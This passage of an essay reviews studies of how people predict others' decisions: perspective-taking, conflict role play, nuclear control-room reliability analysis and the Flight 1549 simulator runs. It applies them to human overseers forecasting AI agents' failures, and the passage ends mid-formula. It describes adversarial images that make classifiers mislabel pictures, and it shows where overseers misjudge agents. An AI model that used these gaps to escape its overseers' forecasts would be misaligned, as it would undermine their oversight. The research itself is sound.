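Some predictors asked about only half of the statements. They improved on those but did no better than the control group on the rest. The statements were largely unrelated, so an answer to one didn't help with the others. The improvement came only from the specific facts these predictors learned in the conversation. Their confidence barely changed, and every group thought it had got between 12 and 15 right.

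The pictures helped because, like a partner's answers, they gave the predictor new information. The instruction to imagine only told her to rework what she already had, so it did not help. Likewise, the billing overseer learns something new from the agent's actual prompt but not from advice to think like the agent. She could also question the agent, as the partners questioned each other, but that works only if the agent's answers about itself are as reliable as a spouse's.

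The instruction to adopt another person's perspective did reduce one error. Eyal and colleagues used a story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the room. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. They knew the violin was in the red one, so the curse of knowledge would raise their estimate for red. Across four experiments, the average estimate for red ranged from 21% to 39% among control participants and from 17% to 30% among those who tried to adopt Vicki's perspective.

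Reducing egocentric bias improves a forecast only when the two people see things differently. Suppose a wife and her husband both rate the year in Paris 6 out of 7. She would predict his rating exactly by assuming he agrees with her. Setting her own view aside and guessing 4 would make her less egocentric but also less accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other better by assuming complete agreement. In the formula from the company earnings experiment, the instruction may lower *w*, the weight on what the predictor herself knows or thinks. But it does not improve her estimate of what the other person thinks, which may be a worse guide than her own view.

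A smaller bias helps when the perspectives differ, as they do in Vicki's violin and the billing repair. But an overseer with an ordinary ticket doesn't know in advance whether the perspectives differ.

These experiments do not prove that considering another person's view is useless. Control participants also predicted another person's thoughts, and many may have taken that person's perspective without being asked. The photographs of strangers showed no situation for participants to imagine. Almost all the questions were about feelings, tastes and opinions, whereas an overseer mostly wants to know what an agent will do.

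### Acting the roles

Experiments on real conflicts are closer to predicting an AI agent, because people have to predict decisions. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to forecast the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would view the situation. Second-year university students were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices instead took on the roles and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

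One of the role plays in Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, was about a pay dispute between nurses and their management. Each group had five players, two for management, two for the union and one mediator, and each player read a description of a single role. They put on name badges, read an account of the dispute and began to negotiate. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character. If they had no agreement after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's services. Each group's forecast was the option on a fixed list that matched its decision. Of the 22 groups, 18 arrived at the real settlement.

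Green tested six conflicts. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) breaks down the results. The judges in the middle column read about the conflict and predicted the decision without acting it out.

| Conflict | Judges, % correct | Role-playing groups, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 5 | 29 |
| Companies considering a distribution deal | 5 | 75 |
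| Football players and team owners, over revenue | 27 | 60 |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 29 | 59 |
| Board of a drug company, over one of its drugs | 34 | 76 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 68 | 82 |

Running each role play with many groups and taking the most common result could be more accurate than the 64% average for role play. In five of the six conflicts, more than half of the groups reached the real decision, so this method would have been right about all five.

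The share of groups that reach an outcome can also serve as a probability for that outcome. In an earlier study, Armstrong and a colleague forecast the outcome of a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher Wiley. Judges' forecasts implied a 12% chance that the talks would end with the contract canceled, and role plays implied 42%. The contract was canceled. Both methods had favored an agreement, but the role plays had a lower log loss, at 1.3 bits compared with 3.1 for the judges.

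### What produces the gain

Extra information does not explain the advantage of role play. Green gave his new judges the full set of materials, including the roles for both sides, and they were right 31% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Armstrong and the same colleague had already found that giving judges the role descriptions did not affect their accuracy. These findings qualify the result with the pictures, where having the same input was enough because a picture produces a feeling in anyone who looks at it. Reading about a strike doesn't produce a negotiation, so the predictor still has to work out how each side would respond to the other.

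More time or expertise does not seem to improve forecasts either. Green also asked 21 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic decisions, to forecast the same conflicts. They averaged 37% accuracy, and only 28% without the drug company case. Those who spent longer on the problem or had more experience were no more accurate.

That leaves acting and interacting, which the experiments never separated. A role player has to respond to offers she didn't foresee, and her response changes what the others do next. Someone thinking alone has to imagine that whole exchange. The players don't need an opponent, since those in the drug company case all belonged to the same board and shared a purpose, but they still talked to each other. The steel company groups had ten players and the nurses' groups had five, but the conflicts also differed, so the effect of group size is just as hard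 to assess. Careful casting seems to matter little. When Green gave the leading roles in the steel company to people who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers, five of eight groups were right, compared with five of nine other groups.

None of these experiments had a group in which one person acted a role against scripted replies. Such a group would be the closest match to an overseer who does an agent's task alone and responds to the computer's output instead of another side's offers. Doing the task gives her real responses to react to, which reading the prompt does not, but nobody knows how much of the rise from about 30% to 60% would remain with a single player. The existing results apply more directly to tasks where several agents negotiate or divide up the work.

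Six or nine conflicts is also a very small sample. Green's 158 role plays repeated the same six decisions, so they are much better evidence of what groups tend to do in those conflicts than of how well the method would work on a new one. Armstrong replies that role play's advantage persisted when he removed any one conflict from the comparison. He also checked whether the researchers had favored conflicts that were hard to judge, and found that role play cut the error by about half for both easy and hard conflicts.

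Reviewers also objected that the people running the sessions expected role play to do best and might have influenced the players, and that some groups had half an hour while others had an hour or more. Armstrong answers that participants generally care more about looking good than about confirming a hypothesis, and he considers the varied timing a strength. But he was not a neutral judge of these objections, because he and his colleagues had produced 119 of the 158 role plays, and he had told Green before the review that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered any substantive concerns.

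Two features of the design probably made the task easier than an overseer's would be. The players saw the list of possible decisions before they started and knew they had to end up with one of them. Someone also wrote the descriptions and chose which facts about a conflict to include. An overseer can use the agent's actual prompt instead of a written description, but she has no list of options.

Role play also takes many people. Green needed 933 for his 158 forecasts. Those who pay for a forecast may not believe it, either. Green recounts how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generating companies before a change in the market. The executives' behaviour in the role play differed so much from what they expected of the real managers that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later said that the exercise had predicted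 what happened, "to our cost".

### A re-enactment that failed

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known case of people failing to predict what others will do. Uzelac and Yang recount in *Obedience to Authority* that Milgram ran them at Yale in the early 1960s using an elaborate deception. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, but the shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In Milgram's 1963 report, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. He had described the procedure to 14 Yale students beforehand, and on average they expected about 1% to do so.

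The students had only a description of the experiment, so putting them closer to the participants' position might have made their predictions more accurate. Günter Bierbrauer tested this in 1979 by having people experience a re-enactment of the experiment before they estimated how others would behave, but they still underestimated obedience.

The re-enactment reproduced the room, the roles and the instructions, but it could not reproduce the belief that a stranger was in pain, or the strain of wanting to stop while a scientist insisted on continuing. Even a real replication can lose these. In *Obedience Lite*, Elms, who worked on the original experiments, argues that Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 won ethical approval by removing much of the stress that had made Milgram's findings so interesting.

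The conflict role plays also lacked real stakes, since no student stood to lose a nurse's pay, but they still produced accurate forecasts. One difference is that Green used the players' actions as the forecast, while Bierbrauer asked people what they thought others would do, which let them fall back on their beliefs about human nature, much as the electricity executives did. An overseer who has just worked through an agent's task would do better to use her own actions as the forecast than to form an opinion about the agent afterward.

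The strain that readers of a description don't feel may matter less when they are predicting an AI agent. Milgram's participants had spent an hour becoming more involved in something they could not undo, and no description could put a reader in that state. A language model has only its prompt, so a person who reads a record of 40 failed repairs has the same record as the model. But she can't know whether the model, trained on the writing of people under pressure, will respond to that record as they would.

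## Simulated-perspective methods in human factors

Human factors is the study of how people work with technical systems such as cockpits, control rooms and software. Specialists often have to predict an operator's mistakes before anyone has used the system. In several of their methods, an analyst works through the operator's task using only what the operator would know, or runs the same equipment under the same conditions. This is closer to an AI overseer's job than acting out a pay dispute is, because the operator responds mainly to a machine. Researchers have compared some of these predictions with what operators did.

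### Stepping through a task as the user

In a cognitive walkthrough, analysts look for the points where a new user of a program will get stuck. *Perspective-based Usability Inspection* (Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman, 1999) describes the procedure. The analysts start with a description of the interface, some tasks, the correct sequence of actions for each task, and a list of assumptions about what the user already knows. They then meet and go through each sequence, answering a fixed set of questions at every action, such as whether the user would know what to do next and would understand the result.

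The written list of assumptions makes a walkthrough more definite than the usual advice to put yourself in someone's shoes, which made people slightly less accurate in experiments by Eyal and colleagues. An analyst could apply the method to the billing repair. The correct sequence includes opening the settings file, so she asks whether anything in the agent's prompt would lead it to look for one. Nothing would, so she can predict that the agent will go wrong at that step. But she can't predict that it will write Ontario's tax rate into the program, because a walkthrough doesn't cover what users do after they leave the correct path.

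Gray and Salzman (1998) reviewed experiments comparing methods of this kind and discussed the results in terms of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A miss is a real problem that the analyst didn't predict, and a false alarm is a predicted problem that users don't have.

Analysts miss many of an interface's usability problems. In an experiment by Heather Desurvire that Zhang and colleagues recount, groups of three people evaluated a telephone-based interface. Some did a cognitive walkthrough, and others did a heuristic evaluation, which means checking the interface against a list of general design principles. With either method, each software developer found about 16% of the problems, and each evaluator with little usability experience found about 8%. People with at least three years of human-factors work did better with heuristic evaluation than with the walkthrough. Heuristic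 evaluation also did well in *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991), in which four groups evaluated the same product before its release, each with a different technique. The specialists doing heuristic evaluation found the most serious problems for the least effort, though they also reported many trivial ones.

Two analysts can also get different results from the same walkthrough. Jacobsen and John (1999) followed two beginners who kept diaries while applying the method to the specification of a multimedia program. Both found it easy to learn but tedious, and they applied it differently and reached different results. Two people are too few to show how common this is.

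Zhang and colleagues thought that inspections worked poorly partly because one person had to look for every kind of problem at once. In their perspective-based inspection, each inspector takes the viewpoint of a new user, an experienced user, or a user who has just made an error. An inspector with the error viewpoint lists the mistakes someone could make, such as skipping a question or typing before clicking on a field. For each mistake, she checks whether the program would prevent it, make it obvious and help the user undo it.

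They tested this on 24 professionals at a government organization, who each had up to 100 minutes to inspect two versions of an online form. Twelve used general principles, and the other twelve took the viewpoints, four to each. The table gives the average percentage of each type of problem that one inspector found.

| Problems affecting | Version A, general principles | Version A, assigned viewpoint | Version B, general principles | Version B, assigned viewpoint |
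|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.7 | 26.3 |
| Experienced users | 15.9 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 28.0 |
| Users who make errors | 14.3 | 33.9 | 9.0 | 29.3 |

The gains for new users and for errors were statistically significant, but the gain for experienced users was not. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the inspectors were experienced with such forms and already saw them as experienced users do. If so, an overseer would gain most from such a procedure when the agent's position is very different from her own.

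The gains may not have come from taking a viewpoint. Each viewpoint came with a checklist of specific questions, such as whether the form indicates the format for an entry, and a checklist may help even if inspectors don't imagine being the user. Some inspectors said they couldn't follow the technique properly, and almost nobody looked at the instructions again for the second form.

Even the better method missed most of the known problems. A team of three inspectors, one for each viewpoint, found 28% of them in version A and 33% in version B, compared with 22% and 24% for three people using general principles. The true miss rates could be higher, because the list of known problems came from the inspectors as well as seven people in a pilot study and two outside experts, and any problem they all overlooked doesn't count as a miss. Nobody watched members of the public fill in the form, so some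 problems on the list may never trouble a real user. The researchers discarded reports that they judged not to be problems, but they don't say how many, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Andrew Sears provides some evidence on false alarms. His inspectors worked through users' tasks with guiding questions before exploring freely, and they found about as many problems as heuristic evaluators did, with far fewer false alarms.

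A company that uses a walkthrough to forecast an agent's failures should have several people do it separately. In version B, the inspectors with viewpoints together found 49 problems, only six of which were found under all three viewpoints. In both versions, some of the most serious problems were found by only one inspector.

### Predicting errors in a nuclear control room

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Engineers use it to account for human failures as well as equipment failures when they calculate the risk of an accident. Many of its methods start with a base probability and adjust it for factors such as stress, training and the quality of the instruments. Others have analysts write accounts of how a crew could come to fail and judge how likely those accounts are. To write one, an analyst has to follow the emergency as the crew would see it,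 which brings the analyst closer to the crew's position than adjusting a probability does.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compared both kinds of prediction with the behavior of real crews. Fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts estimated how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews had no warning of the scenarios, the analysts didn't know how the crews had done, and the staff who assessed the crews hadn't seen the predictions.

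One emergency was a burst tube in a steam generator, where the reactor's heat boils water. Each crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this when the instruments worked, but seven did not when the radiation readings that help locate the leak also failed.

Another emergency cut off the generators' water supply. Once the water level in two generators drops below 12%, the procedure requires crews to start "bleed and feed", which cools the reactor by releasing hot coolant and pumping in fresh water. In the harder version, two of the three level gauges were faulty and stayed above 12%, so the readings never met this condition. Of the ten crews with usable data, seven failed to start before the generators ran dry. Two of the other three started only because they had accidentally raised the reactor's pressure, which is a separate trigger. Only one crew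 worked out that the gauges were wrong. Others had the level trends on their screens but were too absorbed in restoring the water supply to examine them.

According to the NRC, all the teams of analysts received the same scenarios, procedures and details of the simulator and crews, and each team saw the answers to every other team's questions. Yet their estimates for a single task in the burst-tube emergency varied by as much as a factor of 100, even without the highest and lowest, and in the water-supply emergency by about a factor of ten. No method was consistently more cautious than the others. So overseers given the same material about an agent may still make very different forecasts.

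Many estimates were too low for the hardest tasks. One team estimated a 2.5% chance of failure on a task that every crew failed. That forecast has a log loss of 5.3 bits per crew, compared with 1 bit for a 50% guess. The team had assumed that a crew has finished its diagnosis once it opens the right procedure. In the simulator, crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the procedure, and they could go wrong at any step. An overseer makes the same assumption if she reads an agent's standing instructions and expects the agent to recognize each situation they cover.

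Analysts were also too pessimistic about recovery. Most followed the standard practice of treating one failure as a sign that the next is more likely. If a crew had missed the moment to start bleed and feed, they estimated a substantial chance that it would also fail to start it before the reactor core was damaged. One team estimated 31%. All seven crews that had missed the moment still started bleed and feed in time to protect the core. The NRC suggests that analysts should pay more attention to the new information a crew receives as conditions change, and less to fixed facts, such as the crew and procedure being the same. The billing agent could recover in a similar way if a later test failed for a customer in Alberta.

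The narrative methods often described what the crews went on to do, but their probabilities were no more accurate than those of other methods. Some analysts, using various methods, identified the difficulties that crews would face but did not raise their estimates of failure to match. Following the operator's view of the task seems to have been more useful for predicting how a crew would fail than how often.

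Most methods estimate how a typical, well-trained crew will perform, because analysts usually assume that detailed procedures keep crews on much the same path. In Halden, crews varied far more than this, taking different paths through the same procedures. One crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump before moving on to the valve that would solve its problem. An overseer who works through a task once sees only one of the paths an agent might take.

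The analysts' situation didn't match the crews' either, because they had descriptions of the scenarios, which the crews lacked, and they didn't have to run the plant while making their predictions. Knowing what was wrong may have made the faults seem easier to spot, but the study didn't test this. It also couldn't check the estimates for easy tasks very well. If none of 14 crews fails a task, the study's 90% interval for the probability of failure still runs from 0.01% to 13%. A company can run an AI agent thousands of times on the same task, so it can test a forecast of rare failures much more strictly.

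A later US study assigned several teams to each method, which let researchers separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. The NRC reports that the study's findings largely agreed with those from Halden.

### Reconstructing a decision after an accident

Accident investigators know what the operator did and have to find out why. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, recommends the principle of *local rationality*, that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they know, what they are paying attention to and what they are trying to achieve. An investigator who finds an action senseless should therefore suspect that she doesn't fully understand the operator's situation. Applying the principle also guards against hindsight bias, which Fischhoff measured.

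The principle helps an investigator decide where to look, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because more than one action can make sense from the same position. The billing agent, for example, could reasonably edit tax.py or search for the source of the zero. The principle is also less reliable for a language model than for a pilot, since some of a model's steps may not follow from reasons.

The investigation of US Airways Flight 1549 shows how hard it is to reconstruct an operator's position. In January 2009, the aircraft hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 3,000 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. Three months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots fly the same situation in Airbus simulators to test whether the aircraft could have reached a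 runway. The simulators reproduced the accident's winds, temperature, weight and flight path, and the pilots used the airline's checklist for losing both engines.

The pilot landed safely at an airport in eight of the 15 usable attempts. Pilots did best on LaGuardia's runway 13, where five of seven attempts succeeded. CBS News ran the headline "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", although its article also said that ditching had been the better choice.

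The simulator pilots had the captain's aircraft, instruments and checklist, but they also had a full briefing. In the successful attempts, they turned toward an airport as soon as the thrust failed. The real crew first had to recognize what had happened, establish how much thrust was left and decide what to do. To allow for this, the NTSB made one run with a 35-second delay, again aiming for runway 13. The pilot didn't land successfully. A single run is weak evidence of exactly how much time the captain had, but it shows how much the briefing could matter. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB supported the captain's decision to ditch.

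An engineer who reconstructs an AI agent's failure can make the same mistake. If someone tells her that the tax rates are in a missing settings file and asks whether she could have found it with the agent's tools, she will probably say yes, correctly. But the agent had to use part of its run to discover what kind of problem it had. In a fair reconstruction, she gets the original ticket without a briefing, and the commands she uses to work out what kind of problem she has count toward the agent's limit.

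The crew also didn't have time to finish the checklist. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much longer before reaching the ground. Its guidance on ditching was in the last of three parts, and the pilots never got past the first. An investigator reading the checklist at a desk could easily wonder why they hadn't followed that guidance.

The briefing did much less harm to another test in the same sessions. The NTSB tested whether pilots could touch down on water at the shallow half-degree angle assumed in the aircraft's certification. In 11 of 12 usable runs they came down more steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Sullenberger's angle was 3.4 degrees. The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, leveled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow until it settled. Most of the pilots failed even though they knew exactly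 what to do, so the difficulty of the task explains Sullenberger's steep landing better than any lack of skill on his part. Had Airbus run this test before certification, it could have predicted the failure. Extra knowledge makes a problem easy to recognize, but the solution may remain almost as hard to carry out. An overseer can therefore learn something about a fiddly editing tool by trying it herself, even if she already knows which edit the agent should make.

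### Disability simulation and the novice problem

Working under the same constraint as someone else can make a person worse at predicting them. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found this with simulations of blindness, which teachers often use to help sighted people understand blind people. In two experiments, they had college students pour water into a glass, sort coins and find their way around a building while blindfolded for about 30 minutes. Other students did the same tasks without blindfolds, watched videos of the simulation or only heard a description of it. Everyone then rated how well the average blind person could do various jobs and manage everyday life, compared with the average sighted person.

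The blindfolded students gave lower ratings in both experiments, by 0.55 and 0.38 standard deviations. Silverman reports in *The Perils of Playing Blind* that 52% of them thought blind people were less able to live independently in their own homes, compared with 32% of the other students. They also thought blind people felt more fear, confusion and distress from day to day, feelings they had just had themselves.

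Silverman (2017), who has been blind since birth, explains this in *The Impact of Disability Simulations* as a confusion between becoming blind and being blind. The students had canes but no instruction in using them, and half an hour is too short to learn much. When the researchers asked them to imagine going blind and to graph how limited they would be over the next three years, nearly everyone began at nine or ten out of ten. All the groups expected to adapt, but the blindfolded students, who had vividly experienced only the start of blindness, expected to adapt more slowly and to be more limited at the end.

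The experiments compared the students' ratings with each other, not with the measured abilities of blind people, so they show which way the blindfold shifted the students' judgments but not how accurate those judgments were.

Simulations can still make people kinder without making them more accurate. In a 1972 experiment, students who had spent 25 minutes crossing their campus in a wheelchair were more willing to help a disabled person four months later. *Crip for a Day* (2017) reports two further experiments in which simulations made participants feel more concern for disabled people and more helpless themselves, but did not improve their attitudes toward interacting with disabled people. Silverman describes a preschool aide who tried a wheelchair to understand a boy with cerebral palsy. Afterward she began pushing his chair and helping him with other things that he had already shown he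 could do alone.

An overseer could react similarly to an agent's interface. Suppose the agent books travel and receives each web page as several thousand words of text, listing every link, button and field without any layout. She tries it, loses her place on the second page and takes ten minutes to find the departure date. She may then predict that the agent will fail, or require it to ask for approval at every step. But her trouble comes mostly from being used to looking at pages, whereas the model learned from enormous amounts of text and code and may find the date immediately. Silverman notes that a simulation may have almost no connection with the experience of someone born disabled, who never went through the loss, and the model likewise never had to switch from a screen to text.

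Silverman's remedy is to teach people the skills before they draw conclusions. Sighted people training for one certificate in teaching blind travelers must complete at least 400 hours of immersion training, much of it with a cane and a blindfold, before they start their coursework. Silverman says nobody has yet properly tested whether such training improves people's judgments. For an overseer, the equivalent would be several days working through text listings before forecasting. Researchers who ask people to act as a robot, using only its limited senses, have the same reason to let them practice first.

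However, practice would help the overseer less than it helps a sighted person learning to use a cane under a blindfold. The trainee and a blind traveler both rely on human hearing and touch, so the trainee can learn to use the cane in much the same way. The overseer can learn where a listing usually puts the date, but she will never take in 5,000 words at once, and the difficulties she still has after practice will differ from the model's.

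The comparison with blindness also assumes that the agent has more experience than the overseer, which is sometimes untrue. A blind person remembers what she learns about her kitchen, but an agent keeps only its stored notes between sessions. If the company has just written its own booking tool, with commands unlike any in the model's training, the agent starts each session as a beginner with that tool. The overseer's confusion over a badly named command could then be a good clue to where the agent will go wrong.

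The blindfolded students also erred consistently by underestimating ability, whereas an overseer may err in both directions. She might read a table of fares at a glance and assume that the agent can too, when it actually mixes up the columns once the page is converted to text. Her first hour with the interface could make her too pessimistic about the agent's ability to find the departure date and too confident about its ability to compare the fares.

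## Experiments on people predicting machines from the same input

An analyst who works through the task of a nuclear crew or an airline pilot can expect them to react roughly as she does, because they are people, but an overseer can't assume this of a machine. In three sets of experiments, researchers showed people roughly the same input that a machine received and asked them to predict its response. The machines were image classifiers, an agent that plays a video game and a chatbot, all simpler or older than the agents companies now use.

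### A classifier's mistakes

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list. Researchers can make pictures, called adversarial images, that cause it to fail. Some are meaningless patterns that the classifier labels with high confidence as a familiar object, such as a round golden blob that it labels a bagel. Others are ordinary photographs with a small alteration, such as a daisy that it labels a jaguar because of colored noise in one corner. These mistakes look so strange that many researchers took them as evidence that classifiers process images very differently from people.

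Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict an image classifier's mistakes. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to "think like a machine". In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 meaningless patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. Each pattern came with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other patterns. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

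People agreed with AlexNet less often as the choice got harder. When the wrong label was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, people picked its first choice 62% of the time. When they chose among all 48 labels, they matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected by chance.

Zhou and Firestone then gave another group the same patterns and 48 labels, but asked only "What is this?" and didn't mention a machine. These people also matched AlexNet about 10% of the time, so for meaningless patterns, people who tried to think like a machine did no better than people who said what they saw. Eyal and colleagues likewise found that telling people to take someone else's perspective didn't make them more accurate.

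People may have succeeded partly because the experiment made them pick the label that fit best, as a classifier must. Zhou and Firestone point out that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier can't make that distinction because it has to choose a label. Someone free to give any answer would probably have called the bagel pattern a yellow blob.

A person's own answer doesn't help her predict how a machine will label an altered photograph. In one experiment, a patch of noise in the corner of a photograph of a subway train had caused a classifier to label it a milk can, though anyone asked would say it showed a train. Zhou and Firestone offered people only the machine's label and a random wrong one, and people picked the machine's label 73% of the time. But they knew that the machine had made a mistake, and the correct answer wasn't among the choices.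 An overseer has neither advantage, so she has to predict that the classifier will fail on a photograph before she can guess how.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed these results and found them much weaker than they had seemed. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was 88% in the test with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random in that test would match the machine about once, so a participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would have met the same standard.

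The 62% and 10% figures above come from this reanalysis, which averages each person's agreement over all the pictures. An average of 10% is about five pictures out of 48, and nobody matched the machine on even half of the 48. On 21 of the pictures, people did no better than chance. A few others were easy because they looked like the label, including one that clearly resembled a chain-link fence.

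Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were mostly ruling out labels by superficial features such as color. To test this, they took ten of the patterns and gave each one three wrong labels that also fitted it. For a pattern containing a glowing orange curve, people chose between "volcano" (the network's label), "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across the ten patterns, they picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above chance (25%). Another group saw the same patterns with randomly chosen wrong labels and picked the network's label 49.8% of the time.

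The choice of pictures mattered just as much. For each of ten labels, the researchers had five patterns that the network classified with over 99% confidence. One group of people picked the pattern that looked most like each label and the one that looked least like it. Other people then did far better than chance on the most similar patterns and worse than chance on the least similar ones. An earlier version of the reply, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), reports a similar spread for single pictures. With ten labels to choose from, between 5% and 59% of people agreed with the network, depending on the pattern.

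Pictures that resemble television static gave the most contradictory results. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment, people saw eight of them and had to find the one that a classifier had labeled, for example, a robin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and they improved over the eight trials. Some of this could have come from elimination, since all eight pictures stayed on the screen. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static pictures by a standard method, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

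Random wrong labels make the task easy and hand-picked ones make it hard, so neither 74% nor 28.5% is a typical accuracy. The hard version is probably closer to an overseer's situation, because the classifier's 1,000 labels are likely to include several that fit the colors and shapes in any picture, and the overseer doesn't get a shortlist.

People and classifiers also didn't receive quite the same input. A classifier gets the numerical value of every pixel, while a person sees a picture on a monitor. Zhou and Firestone note that some alterations are too small to change what the monitor displays, so no one could see them. They suggest that this limit of eyesight, rather than a difference in how people and machines recognize objects, may explain why people can't predict some mistakes. Dujmović and colleagues disagree because a single method can produce both patterns people can read and patterns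 they can't, and because classifiers often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

Their last experiment supports this. It used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten different networks labeled the same way. When the wrong labels were plausible, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance, but they agreed with each other more than with the networks. So people shared a way of responding to these pictures that differed from the one the networks shared.

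All this work is about classifiers that are now old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares older and newer models that describe pictures in words. The older models often missed relevant objects, including a flashlight that Google's Gemini found, whereas the newer models' descriptions were about as good as people's. What a person sees in an ordinary picture should therefore be a better guide to what a newer model will report. But nobody in the study tried to predict a model, so it doesn't show that people would make or expect the remaining errors. There seems to be no version of Zhou and Firestone's experiment that uses these newer models.

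### A game-playing agent's landings

Unlike a classifier, which responds once to each picture, an agent acts repeatedly and its actions change what happens next. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had people predict an agent playing the game Lunar Lander. The player fires a spacecraft's main and side engines and must land it between two flags before time runs out.

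The 119 participants, students in Zurich, first played 30 rounds themselves, and only about 10% of their landings succeeded. Then they watched recordings of 20 landings by the AI agent and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the participant predicted whether the landing would succeed. Correct predictions could earn them money, but they didn't find out during the task which ones were correct.

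The agent had learned the game through reinforcement learning, playing many rounds and gradually adjusting its policy to land more often. It tended to steer outside the flags and then slide along the ground until it was between them, whereas people usually tried to steady the craft in the center and then come down. Kandul and colleagues made sure the agent and the human operator succeeded equally often in the recordings, so any difference in predictability would come from how they flew.

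People predicted the human's landings correctly about 67% of the time and the agent's about 58%. The gap was about the same whether or not participants knew which landings were the agent's, so their general ideas about AI don't seem to have caused it. The researchers attribute it to the agent's unfamiliar way of flying.

The participants' accuracy of 58% was above the 50% expected from coin flips but slightly below the 60% they would have achieved by always predicting a successful landing, even though they had watched at least half of every flight. They had no feedback from which to learn that 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, but an overseer with a log of the agent's earlier results would know its success rate.

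Participants who knew they were watching the agent correctly predicted 62% of its successes but only 54% of its failures, so they were not simply too pessimistic. These results don't fit well with the explanation that people saw the agent heading outside the flags and predicted failure for landings that went on to succeed.

Participants also didn't notice that the agent was harder to predict. When asked how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for the agent as for the human. An overseer who made the same mistake wouldn't know to check the agent's work more carefully than a colleague's.

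Participants who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but not more accurate. A participant whose own success rate was 10 percentage points higher expected to get about 2 percentage points more of her predictions right. This counts against the idea that an overseer should learn to do the agent's task well before she forecasts, but the evidence is limited because so few participants could land at all. Someone who has mastered the game might understand the agent's technique in a way that these students couldn't.

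The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of *trying* the task, because all the participants played 30 rounds. No group predicted landings without having played, so we can't tell whether playing helped.

It's also unclear how closely the participants' information matched the agent's. They had used the same controls under the same time limit, but they watched images of the flight, and Kandul and colleagues don't state what input their agent received. Lunar lander agents commonly get a short list of numbers, such as the craft's position, speed and tilt, and no images. If this one did, it had the exact speed of descent at every moment, while the participants had to judge it by eye.

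All 119 people predicted the same agent and, it seems, the same human operator. The experiment is good evidence that this agent was harder to predict than this operator, but another agent might have learned to land more like a person.

### A chatbot's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an overseer reading an agent's prompt. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine economic choices with real money at stake, such as how much of a sum to give to a stranger and how much to risk on a bet. They then predicted how an AI chatbot would answer the same questions on behalf of a human user. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants weren't told this.

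Participants saw the exact instructions the model had received before each question. The instructions described the model as "a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant" and told it that the user was busy and might earn tokens, each worth a tenth of a cent, depending on the answer. Participants earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the model's average answer.

The researchers could measure the model's policy almost directly, because the prompt required the model to begin with its choice and OpenAI's software reports the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens of an answer. They read off the probability of each answer and calculated the average.

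One of the questions was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between two options without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 80 tokens. If both defect, each gets 70. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 60. Each player therefore earns 10 more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. (Participants saw the options as A and B, without the words "cooperate" and "defect".)

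Of the participants, 57% cooperated. On average, they predicted that the model would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. A forecaster who put the chance at 51% would have an average log loss of 1.03 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit she would get by always saying 50%.

He and colleagues compare such predictions using a measure of relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = (distance from the prediction to people's own average) ÷ (that distance + distance from the prediction to the model's choice)

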